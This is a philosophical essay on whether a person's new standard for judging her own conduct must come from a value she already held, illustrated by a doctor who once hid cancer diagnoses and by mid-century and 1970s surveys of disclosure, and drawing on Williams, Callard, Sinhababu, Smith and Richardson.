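# Whether a new standard for judging one's own conduct must come from a value one already held

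## The question and an example

People sometimes judge their past conduct by a standard they did not use at the time, often because someone else has criticised them. Philosophers who study practical reason (reasoning about what to do) disagree about what must already be true of a person for this to happen. Some hold that she must already have had a value that covered the act and failed to notice that it did. Others hold that experience, training or the criticism itself can give her a standard that was nowhere in her earlier outlook. The dispute bears on whether it is fair to blame someone who could not yet see the fault, and on how someone who starts out with poor values could get better ones.

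A doctor in an American hospital around 1960 finds that her patient has cancer. She tells him that he has an ulcer, tells his wife the truth, and arranges the treatment. She does this out of kindness, because she expects that hearing the word "cancer" would make him lose hope. Months later he finds out and confronts her. He grants that the secret may have spared him some bad weeks, but objects that whether to know and how to spend the time he had were his decisions, and she made them for him. At first she cannot see why this matters. Later she can, and she comes to think that she did wrong in just the way he described.

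The complaint he made would hold even if the deception had worked perfectly. If he had told her instead that patients grow more frightened when their doctors keep things from them, she could have accepted that with the outlook she already had, since she wanted her patients to be less afraid. He also told her no new fact about the act itself. She already knew that he did not know and that she had chosen for him, but she had never counted that against what she did, as she does now.

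### The same change across a profession

The doctor is invented, but American medicine went through something like her change. According to *The Truth about Truth-Telling in American Medicine*, by Sisk, Frankel and colleagues, doctors accepted withholding as the norm for most of American history. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*, by the oncologist Aljubran (2010), collects the mid-century surveys. In 1953, 31 percent of 442 Philadelphia physicians said they always told patients the details of the diagnosis; in a 1960 survey of 5,000 physicians, the figure was 16 percent. In the best-known survey, Oken's *What to Tell Cancer Patients* (JAMA, 1961), 90 percent of 219 Chicago physicians preferred not to tell a cancer patient the diagnosis.

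In the late 1970s, Novack, Plumer and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 699 university-hospital staff (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, JAMA, 1979). Of the 264 who replied, 97 percent preferred to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. A later paper, *Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation*, reports this figure as 98 percent and adds that every respondent agreed that patients have a right to know the diagnosis.

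The two surveys sampled different people, and fewer than four in ten of the second group answered. Both recorded what doctors said they preferred, which may differ from what they did. The figures also don't show how many doctors changed their minds and how many retired and were replaced by younger colleagues with different training. The later respondents did put more weight on medical school and hospital training than Oken's had. Still, sampling alone is unlikely to account for a swing from 90 percent against telling to 97 percent in favour.

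It is much harder to say where the new standard came from. Doctors in both surveys said they based their policy mainly on clinical experience, and Novack and colleagues remark that it had shaped "two opposite policies". The trade publication CancerNetwork reports that further questions in Oken's survey suggested the physicians' preferences really rested on emotional and personal factors that came before the experience. *Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation* lists fear of lawsuits, published guidelines on disclosure, better treatments and a shift in public opinion about patients' rights as causes of the reversal. Aljubran adds the Nuremberg trials, which exposed experiments on people who had not consented, and the rights movements of the 1950s and 1960s. *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?*, a history of the doctor–patient relationship, describes the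 causes of medical paternalism's decline as notoriously hard to identify.

These explanations differ in whether the doctor's standards changed. If treatments improved, a doctor who cared only about her patients' welfare would have had good reason to start telling them they had cancer, without any change in her standards. Fear of lawsuits would have changed her practice but not her view of right and wrong. She would have been judging herself by a new standard only if she came to think that patients were entitled to know. The unanimous endorsement of a right to know is the best sign that many doctors came to think this, but it is no evidence of whether they drew the new standard from something they already valued or got it some other way. Hearing the opposite view was evidently not enough by itself to change doctors' minds, since 60 to 64 percent of the American public said in surveys in 1948,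 1955 and 1962 that a person with cancer should be told.

### Terms, and the prior-value claim

A *standard of evaluation* is a respect in which a person judges conduct, including her own, to be appropriate or inappropriate. "Did this spare the patient pain?" and "Was this mine to decide?" express different standards. A *value* is something she cares about for its own sake and uses in judging what to do. One of the doctor's values was her patients' welfare, and several of her standards served it. A *commitment* is a standard to which she holds herself, so that she sees falling short of it as a failing. The doctor in the example ends up with a commitment, but a person can also apply a standard without being committed to it. Another doctor who has studied her hospital's disclosure rules might reliably sort acts into permitted and forbidden, yet feel only annoyance when one of her own acts is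 forbidden.

A person brings existing motivations to such a change. In *Internal and external reasons* (1980), the British philosopher Bernard Williams calls all of these together her *motivational set*. The set includes desires, dispositions of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and projects. These need not be selfish, and she may be unaware of some of them. Deliberation can add to the set or remove things from it.

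A *sound deliberative route* is a path of correct reasoning, which can include imagination, from a person's motivational set to a conclusion about what to do. On Williams's account, a person deliberates when she finds the means to an end, but also when she fits several aims together by pursuing them one after another, or when she wants entertainment and decides what would make an evening entertaining. She may also picture an outcome so concretely that she starts or stops wanting it. The doctor might reason this way by imagining herself in the bed while everyone else in the room knows what she does not.

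According to the *prior-value claim*, every new standard an agent adopts is an instance of a value they already held. On this view, the doctor already cared about something like people running their own lives. Perhaps this showed in her anger at her father for trying to choose her career. The patient got her to see that her silence also interfered with someone running their own life.

The claim is attractive mainly because it explains why his words took hold. People shrug off rebukes that appeal to nothing they care about. If the complaint had been connected to nothing the doctor cared about, it is hard to see why she would not have shrugged it off too.

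The prior-value claim is still a strong one. It covers every new standard, so a single clear counterexample would refute it. It is also stronger than the claim that people reason their way to new standards from what already moves them. That reasoning can start from a loyalty or an emotional reaction, and neither has to be a value that the new standard is an instance of. Someone could therefore hold that people reach every new standard through sound deliberation and still reject the prior-value claim.

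### The dilemma about acquiring values

A puzzle about whether a person can give herself a new value seems to support the claim. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts it from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who argued in 1994 that people cannot create the values from which they act and so are not morally responsible for their actions. Callard sets responsibility aside and keeps the difficulty about values.

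According to the argument, a new value is either continuous with the values a person already has or discontinuous with them. If it is continuous, her old values entail it, and in adopting it she only works out the implications of who she already was. If it is discontinuous, it contradicts her old values or is unrelated to them. In that case she acquired it by accident or through outside influence, so she did not bring about the change in herself.

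An obvious reply is that working out the implications of one's values can transform a person. Callard answers with a schematic case in which an agent values an end, E, and discovers that it requires M, which she has always disliked. Suppose a doctor values her patient's welfare (E) but finds it cruel to tell patients bad news (M). She reads that informed patients fare better, and she overcomes her revulsion. This looks like a real change of heart, but we still need to explain why she embraced M instead of giving up E. If she cared about welfare more than she hated telling, her old values settled the matter. If nothing in her settled it, she chose on a whim, and the outcome is luck.

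Perhaps the doctor had always cared about both candour and comfort, without ranking one above the other, and the confrontation led her to choose candour. Callard considers a similar case, Jean-Paul Sartre's young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the fight for his country. Because he already cared deeply about his mother, his choice is not arbitrary, but it also creates no value. We then have to ask how he came to care about her, and the same dilemma arises there. If we keep tracing his values back, we eventually reach a self too undeveloped to create anything.

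A person also cannot get a new value just by concluding that she ought to have it. The doctor might notice that she insists on deciding things for herself and infer that consistency requires her to care about her patients' decisions too. On Callard's account, she has then learned that she is not as she ought to be, but she may still not care about their decisions.

Callard restates the puzzle as two requirements on how a person's earlier and later selves are related. The Continuity Requirement is that one self depends normatively on the other, meaning that norms apply to one because they apply primarily to the other. The Novelty Requirement is that the later self has at least one value that does not depend on the earlier self's values. The requirements conflict only if we assume that the later self always depends on the earlier one. Callard's solution is to reverse this, so that the earlier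 self depends on the later one.

Defenders of the prior-value claim can accept that the doctor worked out who she already was, and add that finding this out may have been slow and painful. People are drawn to that position because the alternative seems hard to accept. Callard cites the philosopher Robert Noggle, who describes a widely shared picture in which a self develops by its own internal logic, and any other change in its core attitudes is not an authentic continuation of it. His examples of such changes are "sudden organic trauma" and "nefarious brain surgery". The doctor's case is very different, because she listened, resisted, thought it over and came round. Anyone who says that a value from outside her old outlook could only have *happened* to her must explain what part her listening and thinking played in the change.

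The example also fits the puzzle only loosely. Callard is interested in people who work at acquiring a value, such as someone trying to learn to love classical music. The doctor was not trying to change. Her change began with something another person did to her, but that is not a problem as long as what she made of it was her own.

### Occurrence, reasons and ownership

People who argue about cases like the doctor's often treat three questions as one. Can a person come to hold a standard that none of her earlier values covered? Can she do so for a reason? And is the standard her own?

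It is hard to deny that such changes occur, since head injuries can alter what people care about. Everyone also had a first value, which cannot have come from an earlier one. A defender of the prior-value claim must therefore either say that newborns already have values or restrict the claim to people with a developed outlook, a group that still includes the doctor.

A separate question is whether the doctor can change *for a reason*. A blow to the head could explain the change without counting in its favour. If asked why she now judges herself as she does, the doctor would say that the decision belonged to the patient. But it is unclear whether this could have been a reason for her before she cared about it and, if not, what reason she had to start caring.

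*Ownership* is distinct from both. A trainee in the 1970s may have picked up the habit of telling patients by copying her seniors, without thinking about why. Ten years on she would defend it against anybody, and by then it is surely hers. A colleague who started telling patients after a ruinous lawsuit had an excellent reason for the new practice, but he never acquired the commitment, and when he lapses he sees a risk rather than a failing.

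Much of the prior-value claim's appeal comes from treating these questions as one. The claim that the doctor could have had no reason to change without an earlier value needs its own defence, and so does the further step that the change could not have been hers without a reason. The trainee's case already counts against the second step. Even if both steps held, they would show only that *reasoned* or *owned* changes need a prior value, not that every new standard comes from one.

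The main answers in the literature divide over these steps:

- Williams holds that an agent can be brought to a new motive by reasoning only if a deliberative route leads to it from motives she already has.
- On a more relaxed version of the prior-value claim, the earlier value may be as vague or formal as "treat patients well", and the new standard settles what that amounts to.
- Hannah Ginsborg's work on rules suggests that a person can take a response as fitting, or unfitting, before she grasps any rule or value that would make it so.
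- Defenders of conversion think that a person can come to see reasons she was blind to, by a change that is not deliberation from her old motives and is not brainwashing either.
- Callard argues that people can work towards a value they only partly grasp, guided by the fuller grasp they hope to reach.
- Some philosophers of blame hold that a critic who treats the doctor as though she already recognised the patient's claim can thereby help to bring it about that she does.

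## The view that new motives are reasoned from old ones

The best case for the prior-value claim starts from the fact that the doctor reached her new standard by reasoning. She heard a complaint, resisted it, thought it over and came to agree with it. If reasoning can only make new motives out of motives a person already has, hers must have started from something in her earlier outlook. That starting point can't have been an interest in some further benefit, such as avoiding lawsuits, because she now cares about her patients' decisions for their own sake. A defender can therefore argue that she must already have cared, for its own sake, about something that her patients' decisions are an instance of.

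The argument depends mainly on its premise about reasoning. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, uses the name "Desire Out? Desire In!" for the principle that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises. He also defends the claim that nobody acts without a desire, and that a desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it is enough for action. Philosophers call such views Humean, after David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that reason is the slave of the passions.

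The principle covers only reasoning. People also get new desires from hunger, illness, habit and the company they keep, without needing a premise. The desire that reasoning starts from doesn't have to be a value either, since a doctor could start from a wish to be liked and reason her way to telling the truth. To get from the principle to the prior-value claim, a defender also needs the other two points in the argument above, that the doctor reasoned and that what she ended up caring about was not merely a means.

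### Why a desire would have to come first

The name of the principle goes back to the American philosopher R. Jay Wallace. In *Cómo argumentar sobre la razón práctica*, the Spanish edition of a 1990 article, Wallace (2006) examines what he calls the teleological argument for the Humean side. According to this argument, anyone who is motivated has a goal. People give up a belief when they find it is false, but when the world doesn't match a goal, they keep the goal and try to change the world. Having a goal therefore can't consist only in having beliefs, so anyone who is motivated must also have a desire.

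Wallace accepts this much but denies that it explains where desires come from. He uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between motivated and unmotivated desires. Thirst is unmotivated, since it simply comes over a person. Someone who wants to go out and buy food has a motivated desire, because she has reasons for it: she thinks it would be good to eat, and the cupboard is empty. On Wallace's account, a person forms a motivated desire because she has come to believe that something is worth doing, and whatever supports the belief also supports the desire. Humeans and their opponents disagree about whether the reasons behind such a belief always include another desire. Wallace concludes that the teleological argument does not settle this, and thinks the anti-Humean side is defensible.

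So once the doctor acts on her patients' right to decide, she certainly wants them to decide, but that is no evidence that she wanted this before.

Sinhababu himself offers the principle as an empirical truth about human beings and allows that other creatures might work differently. Desires, as he describes them, do more than cause action. It is pleasant to think of getting what one wants and unpleasant to think of missing it. People notice things connected with what they want, and vivid images of it strengthen all these effects. Aversions are desires too, but they bring anxiety and relief where other desires bring disappointment and delight. Everyone agrees that hunger, thirst and lust work this way. Sinhababu argues that if the same kind of state can also explain the cases in which people seem to be moved by reasoning alone, we have no need for a second kind of motivation.

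In one of Sinhababu's cases, a teacher has promised to return his students' papers in the morning, and his friends invite him to a party. He stays in and says that he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. Yet he feels anxious at the thought of facing the students empty-handed, and he would be relieved if someone released him from the promise. Such anxiety and relief are typical of aversion, so Sinhababu takes the feeling of obligation to be an aversion to leaving obligations unmet. The doctor's new commitment probably feels more like the teacher's obligation than like hunger, but if Sinhababu is right, it could still have come from desire.

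### Williams's argument that all reasons are internal

Williams reaches a similar conclusion by asking what it is to have a reason. In *Internal and external reasons* he considers Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If his family says that there is a reason for him to enlist, the statement could be *internal*, in which case it is false unless enlisting would serve something in Owen's motivational set. Or it could be *external*, and meant to hold whatever Owen cares about. Williams argues against external reasons roughly as follows:

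1. If something is a reason for a person to act, he could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. An external reason was supposed to hold even while Owen was unmoved, so its holding can't by itself explain his enlisting. What could explain it is his coming to believe that he has this reason.
3. A man who believes that family honour is a reason to enlist is already disposed to act on it. He now has a suitable motive, and an internal statement is true of him. The difficulty is how he came to believe it.
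4. A stirring speech might have brought him round. But defenders of external reasons want him to have acquired the motive by considering the matter correctly. They must therefore hold that correct deliberation would lead him to enlist whatever his motives were at the outset.
5. Deliberation has to start from some motive. If a route led to enlisting from one that Owen had, he had an internal reason all along. If none did, he had nothing to deliberate from.

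Williams concludes that external statements are false, incoherent or a misleading way of making some other point, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted. His argument implies that the patient's complaint gave the doctor a reason only if she could have reached it by deliberating from what already moved her. She could still have changed without a reason, since step 4 allows that a speech might change Owen.

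Few philosophers find the argument convincing as it stands. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (Finlay, 2009) sorts the usual readings of it into four versions and collects serious objections to each. One objection is that Williams assumes what he needs to prove. Someone who believes in external reasons will probably also think that a fully rational person cares about certain things, such as other people's suffering, and will see no reason to measure rationality by what a person can work out from his existing motives. John McDowell answered that a person might come to see a reason by conversion. Another objection, which bears directly on the doctor, is that even if every motive involves a desire, deliberating might itself produce a desire that derives from no earlier one.

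Finlay thinks that these critics have misread Williams. On his reading, Williams begins from an account of what the word "reason" means. To believe that something is a reason for you to act, on this account, is to believe that it would explain your acting if you deliberated soundly. This reading would clear Williams of the charge of covertly assuming a theory of rationality, but it makes his argument depend on an analysis that an opponent can reject.

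Brunero, in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, considers several newer arguments for Williams's conclusion and finds none sufficient. In one, Julia Markovits argues that because what we have reason to believe depends mostly on what we already believe, what we have reason to do should depend on what we already want. Brunero replies with the case of a physician who prescribes a drug that harms her patient. If she was thorough and could not have known about his rare allergy, we don't blame her, which is largely why it seems odd to say that she had reason to believe the drug would harm him. If she knew about the allergy and didn't care, we do blame her. Not caring is a poor excuse, so Markovits's parallel between belief and action fails.

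### How much counts as deliberation

Williams counts many kinds of thinking as deliberation, which makes his position easier to accept. When two aims cannot be reconciled, a person can consider which matters more to her, and Williams denies that this requires measuring both on a common scale. He adds that other people can prompt a person to imagine an outcome more concretely, so the patient's part in the story raises no special problem. The doctor might listen to the patient describe the months he spent planning for a future he didn't have and find that she no longer wants to shield anyone in that way.

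Williams also declines to say where deliberation ends. He sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". Almost any change in a thoughtful person could then count as the result of deliberation from her old motives, which makes the view hard to refute with a counterexample.

This breadth weakens the support for the prior-value claim, because the more kinds of starting point Williams admits, the less likely it is that the starting point was a value. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, interprets Williams's remarks on imagination as a demand for coherence between feeling and action. If a person would be pleased when she imagined some state of affairs, she should also be disposed to bring it about when she can. Suppose the doctor was always liable to be troubled by the thought of a man not being told that he is dying, but had never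 dwelt on it. When she does dwell on it, she acquires a desire to tell, which coheres with her feelings. Beforehand, she had only a susceptibility to being troubled. She did not yet care about such things or use them in judging what to do, so by the definitions given earlier she had no value that covered the case.

Sinhababu allows much less. On his account, imagining something vividly strengthens a desire that is already there. His later *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018) also tightens the principle, so that reasoning creates a new desire only when a person wants some end and believes that something else would make that end more likely. He counts what an end consists in as a means to it, as well as what would cause it, so Williams's example of deciding what would make an evening entertaining still fits. Deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more fits less clearly, because neither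 aim is a means to the other.

### Smith on systematic reasoning

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) describes a kind of reasoning that seems to create desires of a new kind. A person can ask whether her desires make sense as a set, much as a scientist looks for a general law behind scattered observations. If adding a more general desire would explain and justify several specific ones and make the set more coherent and unified, she has grounds to think she ought to have it. According to Smith, as quoted in Hills's *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, the person is asking whether a given desire is for something "itself non-derivatively desirable". A person who reasons well tends to acquire the desires she concludes she should have. Smith calls such a desire *underived* because she does not want its object as a means to anything she wanted before.

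Suppose the doctor resents her father for trying to choose her career, hopes her sister will be free to marry whom she likes, and was angry when a dean withdrew a friend from a course without asking the friend. Nobody has ever connected these attitudes for her. The patient's complaint leads her to see that a general concern for people's control over their own lives would make sense of all three, and she develops that concern.

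The doctor's reasoning may not break Sinhababu's principle as he worded it in 2009, because it starts from desires she already had. Strictly, though, she reasons with a belief about those desires, that a certain addition would make them more coherent. This plainly breaks the principle as he worded it in 2018. Sinhababu objects that on Smith's view people acquire a desire because they believe that rationality requires it, and he accuses Smith of betraying Hume to the followers of Kant, who hold that reason can move people by itself. A Humean can always add a further desire to be coherent and treat the new concern as a means to that. But this isn't very plausible as a description of the doctor, because she would then care about her patients' decisions in order to make her own desires coherent.

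Smith's reasoning counts against the prior-value claim whether or not we accept the principle. The doctor's new concern is more general than anything she cared about before. Her old desires are instances of the new value, but the claim requires the new value to be an instance of an old one. A defender can say that she held the general value all along and that the three resentments were symptoms of it. That may be true of some people. But we would expect the same resentments in someone who minded each case separately and had no general view, so the defender needs a way to tell the two apart.

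Smith himself has withdrawn a different claim. In 1994 he thought that ideal reasoners would all end up wanting the same things for their own sake, but he now calls his argument for this a failure. Two excellent philosophers can each put their views in good order, take account of the other's arguments, and still want different things, because the result of such reasoning depends on what each started with. He still holds that some desires can be criticized for lacking generality, coherence or unity. The change helps the view that new motives come from old ones, since it allows that two doctors with different histories could reason equally well from the same complaint and reach different standards.

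### Roberta and the textile workers

In *Impartial Reason* (1983), the American philosopher Stephen Darwall describes a person who seems to reason her way to a new desire without starting from an earlier one. Sinhababu quotes the case at length. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town, vaguely aware that there is suffering somewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the American South, who suffer from brown lung disease, earn little and face violence from their employers when they try to form a union. She is shocked and dismayed. In the discussion afterwards somebody suggests supporting a boycott, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets. Darwall thinks that her vivid awareness of the workers' situation moved her and that any desire she now has results from that awareness.

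Sinhababu replies that Roberta's shock at the film is evidence of a desire she already had. People are dismayed to learn that something they are averse to is more common than they thought, and Roberta, who had led a sheltered life, has just learned how much suffering there is. A belief alone would not explain why the film was painful to watch.

Darwall anticipated a reply of this kind and gave two arguments against it. The first is that if Roberta had already wanted to relieve suffering, she would have seen the film as an opportunity, which she clearly doesn't. Sinhababu agrees that she doesn't, but says she wanted others not to suffer. Someone with that desire is unhappy to hear of suffering and content if a third party relieves it. Darwall's second argument is that people who want something tend to think about it and look for ways to get it, which Roberta never did. Sinhababu compares her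 aversion with his own strong desire that his mother come to no harm. Most days he doesn't think about it, because he believes she is safe and nothing brings the possibility of harm vividly to mind. If he learned that she was in danger, it would take over his thoughts.

Sinhababu describes Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people and is a little sadistic, to show that imagination needs a desire to work on. Pinkerton sees the same film as Roberta and pictures the workers' lives just as clearly, but he goes looking for a summer job as an anti-union thug. The contrast shows that something besides imagination separates the two, but it can't establish that the difference is a desire. Sinhababu concedes in a note that his opponents may substitute whatever state they think moves people.

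The dispute is therefore about simplicity. An opponent can say that Roberta's belief that the workers are being wronged caused both her dismay and her decision. Sinhababu answers that this adds a second kind of process where one would do. His theory does need fewer kinds of process, but it needs more individual desires. It has to suppose that each person who surprises us by being moved already had a desire that had shown no sign before. This is easy to accept in Roberta's case, because aversion to others' suffering is so common that we would have assumed she had it before she saw the film.

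The Humean explanation requires more assumptions for the doctor than for Roberta. Roberta learned new facts, which can explain her change without any change in her standards. The doctor already knew what she had done, and it had not troubled her. Even when the patient first complained to her face to face, she couldn't see why it mattered. If she already had a strong aversion to people losing control of their own lives, that conversation should have triggered it at once. A Humean can say that her attention was elsewhere, perhaps on defending her kindness against an unfair accusation. That is a reasonable guess, but it adds a second assumption to protect the first, that she had the aversion all along.

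### Wanting to do what is right, whatever it is

A quicker way to find an old value behind every new moral standard is to start from the desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose the doctor has always had this desire. She used to think that sparing her patients was right, and the confrontation persuaded her that letting them decide is right. Her old desire and her new belief together produce the new motive. Sinhababu accepts that people are sometimes motivated this way, as when someone wants to avoid doing wrong, believes that lying is wrong, and so is motivated not to lie. But he thinks that moral motivation more often comes directly from emotional dispositions, such as a tendency to feel guilt.

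If everyone had this wish, every moral standard that anyone adopted would be an instance of one old value. This follows so easily that it raises the question whether the prior-value claim still has any content. The doctor's wish to do right also explains why she started telling patients the truth after she became convinced that they were entitled to it, but not how she became convinced, which is the interesting part of her story. Williams makes a related point about the suggestion that rational people have a standing disposition to do whatever they believe there is reason to do. Such a disposition would explain why a person acts once she has the belief, but we would still need to know what she has come to believe and how she could have come to believe it.

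In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argues that a wish of this kind would be a fault in a good person. "She wants to do what is right" can mean that she wants things that are in fact right, such as honesty towards her friends and an end to other people's pain, or that she wants to do the right thing under that description, and wants honesty only because it turned out to be right. Good people, Smith says, care directly about honesty and about the people close to them. Someone whose only basic moral motive was to do the right thing under that description would have made a fetish of morality. He uses this against philosophers who hold that moral judgments don't motivate by themselves. When an argument changes a good person's mind about what is right, her motives reliably follow, and Smith thinks these philosophers can explain this only by supposing that she has this fetish.

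The doctor's patient might well agree. If he found out that she now told people their diagnoses only because she had learned that it was right, he could fairly complain that she still didn't care about patients deciding for themselves.

There are several replies. Hallvard Lillehammer, in *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (1997), argued that the wish to do right is sometimes just the motive we would hope to find. A doctor who is exhausted, or who dislikes a patient too much to care what he wants, seems conscientious rather than fetishistic if she tells him the truth because it is right. This wish is also hard to do without while one is undecided. A doctor who is unsure whether the patient has a point can't yet be moved by direct concern for his right to decide, but she can be moved by the thought that she may have wronged him and should find out.

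James Dreier, in *Dispositions and Fetishes* (2000), suggested that the standing wish might be a desire about one's other desires. On this view, a good person wants to *come to care* directly about whatever is right. Once the doctor cares directly about her patients' decisions, her attitude to them doesn't look like a fetish. Smith's defenders can answer that such a desire is part of being a coherent agent, so appealing to it concedes his point that a rational person's motives follow her judgments.

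These replies show that the standing wish can be respectable, and that it may well have helped to start the doctor's change. They give less support to the claim that this wish is the old value behind her new standard. If she goes on caring about her patients' decisions only because caring about them is right, Smith's complaint applies to her. If she comes to care about them directly, she has acquired a concern with a different object from the wish, and she could keep it even if she lost all interest in morality as such. The defender's best answer is that respecting patients is part of doing right, and that people can love a part of something for its own sake along with the whole. The earlier value would then have to be one that did not yet specify its parts.

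### The doctor on this view

On the version of the view that fits her best, the doctor had for years been averse to people steering other people's lives. This aversion showed in her anger at her father. It stayed calm on the ward because she could picture a frightened man there, but not an abstraction like "his say in the matter". Sinhababu observes that an aversion to failing in one's obligations is usually calm at a distance and becomes violent when one looks into the eyes of the person one owes. When the patient came back, the doctor had to face him. Once she had stopped defending herself, she began to feel about him what she had felt for herself at eighteen, and her attention turned to other patients she had treated in the same way.

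On this account, the patient prompted the doctor's change, but her motive came from an aversion she already had to people being steered. If this is right, a colleague could have brought her to the same dismay years earlier by making the months one such patient lost as vivid to her as his fear. A doctor who had never minded anyone being steered, including herself, would have left the same conversation resolved only to keep her secrets better.

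## The view that the earlier value was vague or purely formal

A doctor who had never minded people being steered would probably still have wanted to look after her patients well, and a defender of the prior-value claim can start from that aim. Perhaps it was too vague to settle whether she should tell a man that he had cancer, and she worked out what looking after him involved by thinking over his complaint. Some followers of Kant start from something even less specific, the fact that she acts for reasons at all.

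Neither version requires that she had a strong aversion for years without showing it on the ward. But each needs an explanation of how she got from such an indefinite starting point to a specific standard.

### Parts of an end

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends. His example was a doctor, who does not deliberate about whether to heal. The Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai contradicted him in the title of a 1962 paper, *Deliberation is of Ends*. *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*, a Metapsychology review of a collection that includes the paper, says Kolnai objects that the usual model treats the end as fixed and only the means as open. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists him with Williams among those who think that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Once an end is fixed, after all, much of what remains is a question of fact, such as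 which drug will bring down a fever.

The British philosopher David Wiggins thinks Aristotle's remark allows for more than this. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) points out that Aristotle's phrase is "toward the end", which has two uses. A cloak is toward the end of keeping warm because it causes warmth. But something can also be toward an end because it is part of what achieving the end consists in. Wiggins calls this a *constituent* of the end.

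Morphine is a means to the patient's comfort, and the doctor would switch to another drug if that drug worked better. Talking with him about the months he has left isn't a means to caring for him in the same way, because caring for him isn't a separate result she could produce more easily by another method. Whether the conversation is part of caring for him depends on what caring for him consists of.

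Wiggins finds support in Aristotle's remark that choices reveal character better than actions do. If people chose only means, their choices would mostly reveal how skilful they were. On Wiggins's reading, a self-indulgent man's choices reveal his character because they show his mistaken idea of a good life. Similarly, a doctor who cares for patients by reassuring them has a different idea of care from one who cares for them by informing them. Wiggins takes Aristotle to regard finding the right idea as partly an intellectual task, which people can get wrong.

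Sinhababu counts the constituents of an end as means to it. This works well when a person's end is already definite, because she can then have a true or false belief about what it consists in. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, describes a case in which the end was not yet definite. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor invested about half a billion francs in Aramis, a transport system meant to take each passenger straight to his destination without stops or changes. Although a commuter stuck in traffic might say that they should build it at once, nobody could have ordered a part from that description. The designers first had to finish deciding what they wanted.

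Wiggins makes specifying an end sound like discovery, whereas Millgram's designers have to decide. If the doctor discovered what care had always involved, a defender can say that she had misunderstood her own value, but if she had to decide what it involved, it is harder to say that her old value already covered the case.

### Richardson on specifying ends

The American philosopher Henry Richardson named this kind of reasoning *specification* and gave the standard account of it. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, distinguishes it both from deducing a verdict from a rule and from finding means to an end. Deduction needs a rule that holds without exception, and most of the ends and norms that people start from, such as "care for your patients", are not like that. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, gives Richardson's three conditions for one norm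 to specify another:

- Whatever satisfies the specific norm also satisfies the original one, if we read both as exceptionless.
- The specific norm adds substance, for instance about when, how, by what means or towards whom to act. It doesn't merely make an exception.
- What it adds is relevant to the original norm.

"Care for my patients, except the rude ones" fails the second condition, and "care for my patients while wearing a blue tie" fails the third. In Furlan's example of a successful specification, the starting value is respect for patients' autonomy, and the more specific norm is to follow the advance directives that incompetent patients made while they were competent.

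The doctor's end of caring for her patients can be specified in at least two ways. She can care for them by keeping from them distressing news that they can do nothing about (*sparing*), or by making sure they know enough to decide how to spend the time they have (*informing*). Each adds a relevant way of caring, and a doctor who did either would be caring for her patient in the loose, everyday sense. But she can't do both for a man with incurable cancer.

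Someone might object that lying to a patient was never a way of caring for him, so sparing fails the first condition. That may be right, but then the doctor's end was not vague on this point. It ruled out the ulcer story, and she failed to notice. To show this, a defender would need some sign that she understood care that way, but she had thought of the lie as a kindness.

Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), says that a person can choose between specifications without being arbitrary by specifying an end so that it best fits all her other ends. A trained eye for the situation helps her notice which of them are involved. Suppose the doctor also wants to be honest with people who trust her, keep her patients hopeful, stay on good terms with her colleagues and run her own life. Informing fits her honesty and her independence, but it conflicts with keeping patients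 hopeful until she specifies that end as helping them to hope for things that could really happen. Sparing fits her wish to keep patients hopeful and to get on with colleagues who do the same, but it conflicts with her honesty until she specifies honesty as not deceiving people for her own advantage. People think of honesty this way when they plan a surprise party. Each specification therefore fits her other ends after one adjustment.

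### Whether coherence can supply the standard

The doctor's new standard may be an instance of her old value. But if sparing the dying man would also have been an instance of it, the old value explains why she needed some view about what to tell him, but not why she came to hold this one.

The problem is worse when she judges her past conduct. The ulcer story satisfied her old end as she then understood it, yet she now condemns the story, so she can't be judging it by the old end alone.

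A principle can be specified in many ways, so we need some method of comparing the specifications, and Furlan thinks that defenders of specification have not fully worked one out. He also argues that Richardson wants two incompatible things, for the specific norm to preserve the original and for specifying to change the norm's content. Richardson could reply that the doctor still cares for her patients and has only narrowed what she counts as care, but that narrowing is what we want to explain.

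Richardson replies that no single end has to provide all the support. In *Practical coherence*, a later chapter of the same book, he denies that a person's norms form a pyramid in which all support comes from a few at the top. When a person moves from a norm to a conclusion that doesn't follow deductively, her other norms can support the move. So the doctor's outlook as a whole favours informing, and it is a mistake to test whether her end of care favoured it by itself.

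Richardson's *Moral Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts this with the view of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that people can rationally resolve a conflict between two considerations only by appealing to a third that is more general and better supported. Richardson sides with John Rawls, who thought that people may also revise a general principle in the light of a particular judgment. Garver's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book, adds that Richardson considers some of our firmest judgments quite concrete. The doctor may be surer that she was wrong to let this man book a summer cottage he would not live to see than she is of any definition of care. That judgment would count heavily against sparing. But she did not make it while she was keeping the secret, so a defender of the prior-value claim can't count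 it among the values she already held.

Two specifications may fit all the doctor's norms equally well. Richardson accepts this openness, writing in a passage Garver quotes that "it is the sovereign deliberator who declares closure", not some ultimate principle. Callard's dilemma suggests that the doctor would then be choosing on a whim. That seems too harsh, because she could give good reasons for informing and go on living by them. But she could also have given good reasons for sparing, so although her choice would be reasoned, her earlier values would not have determined it.

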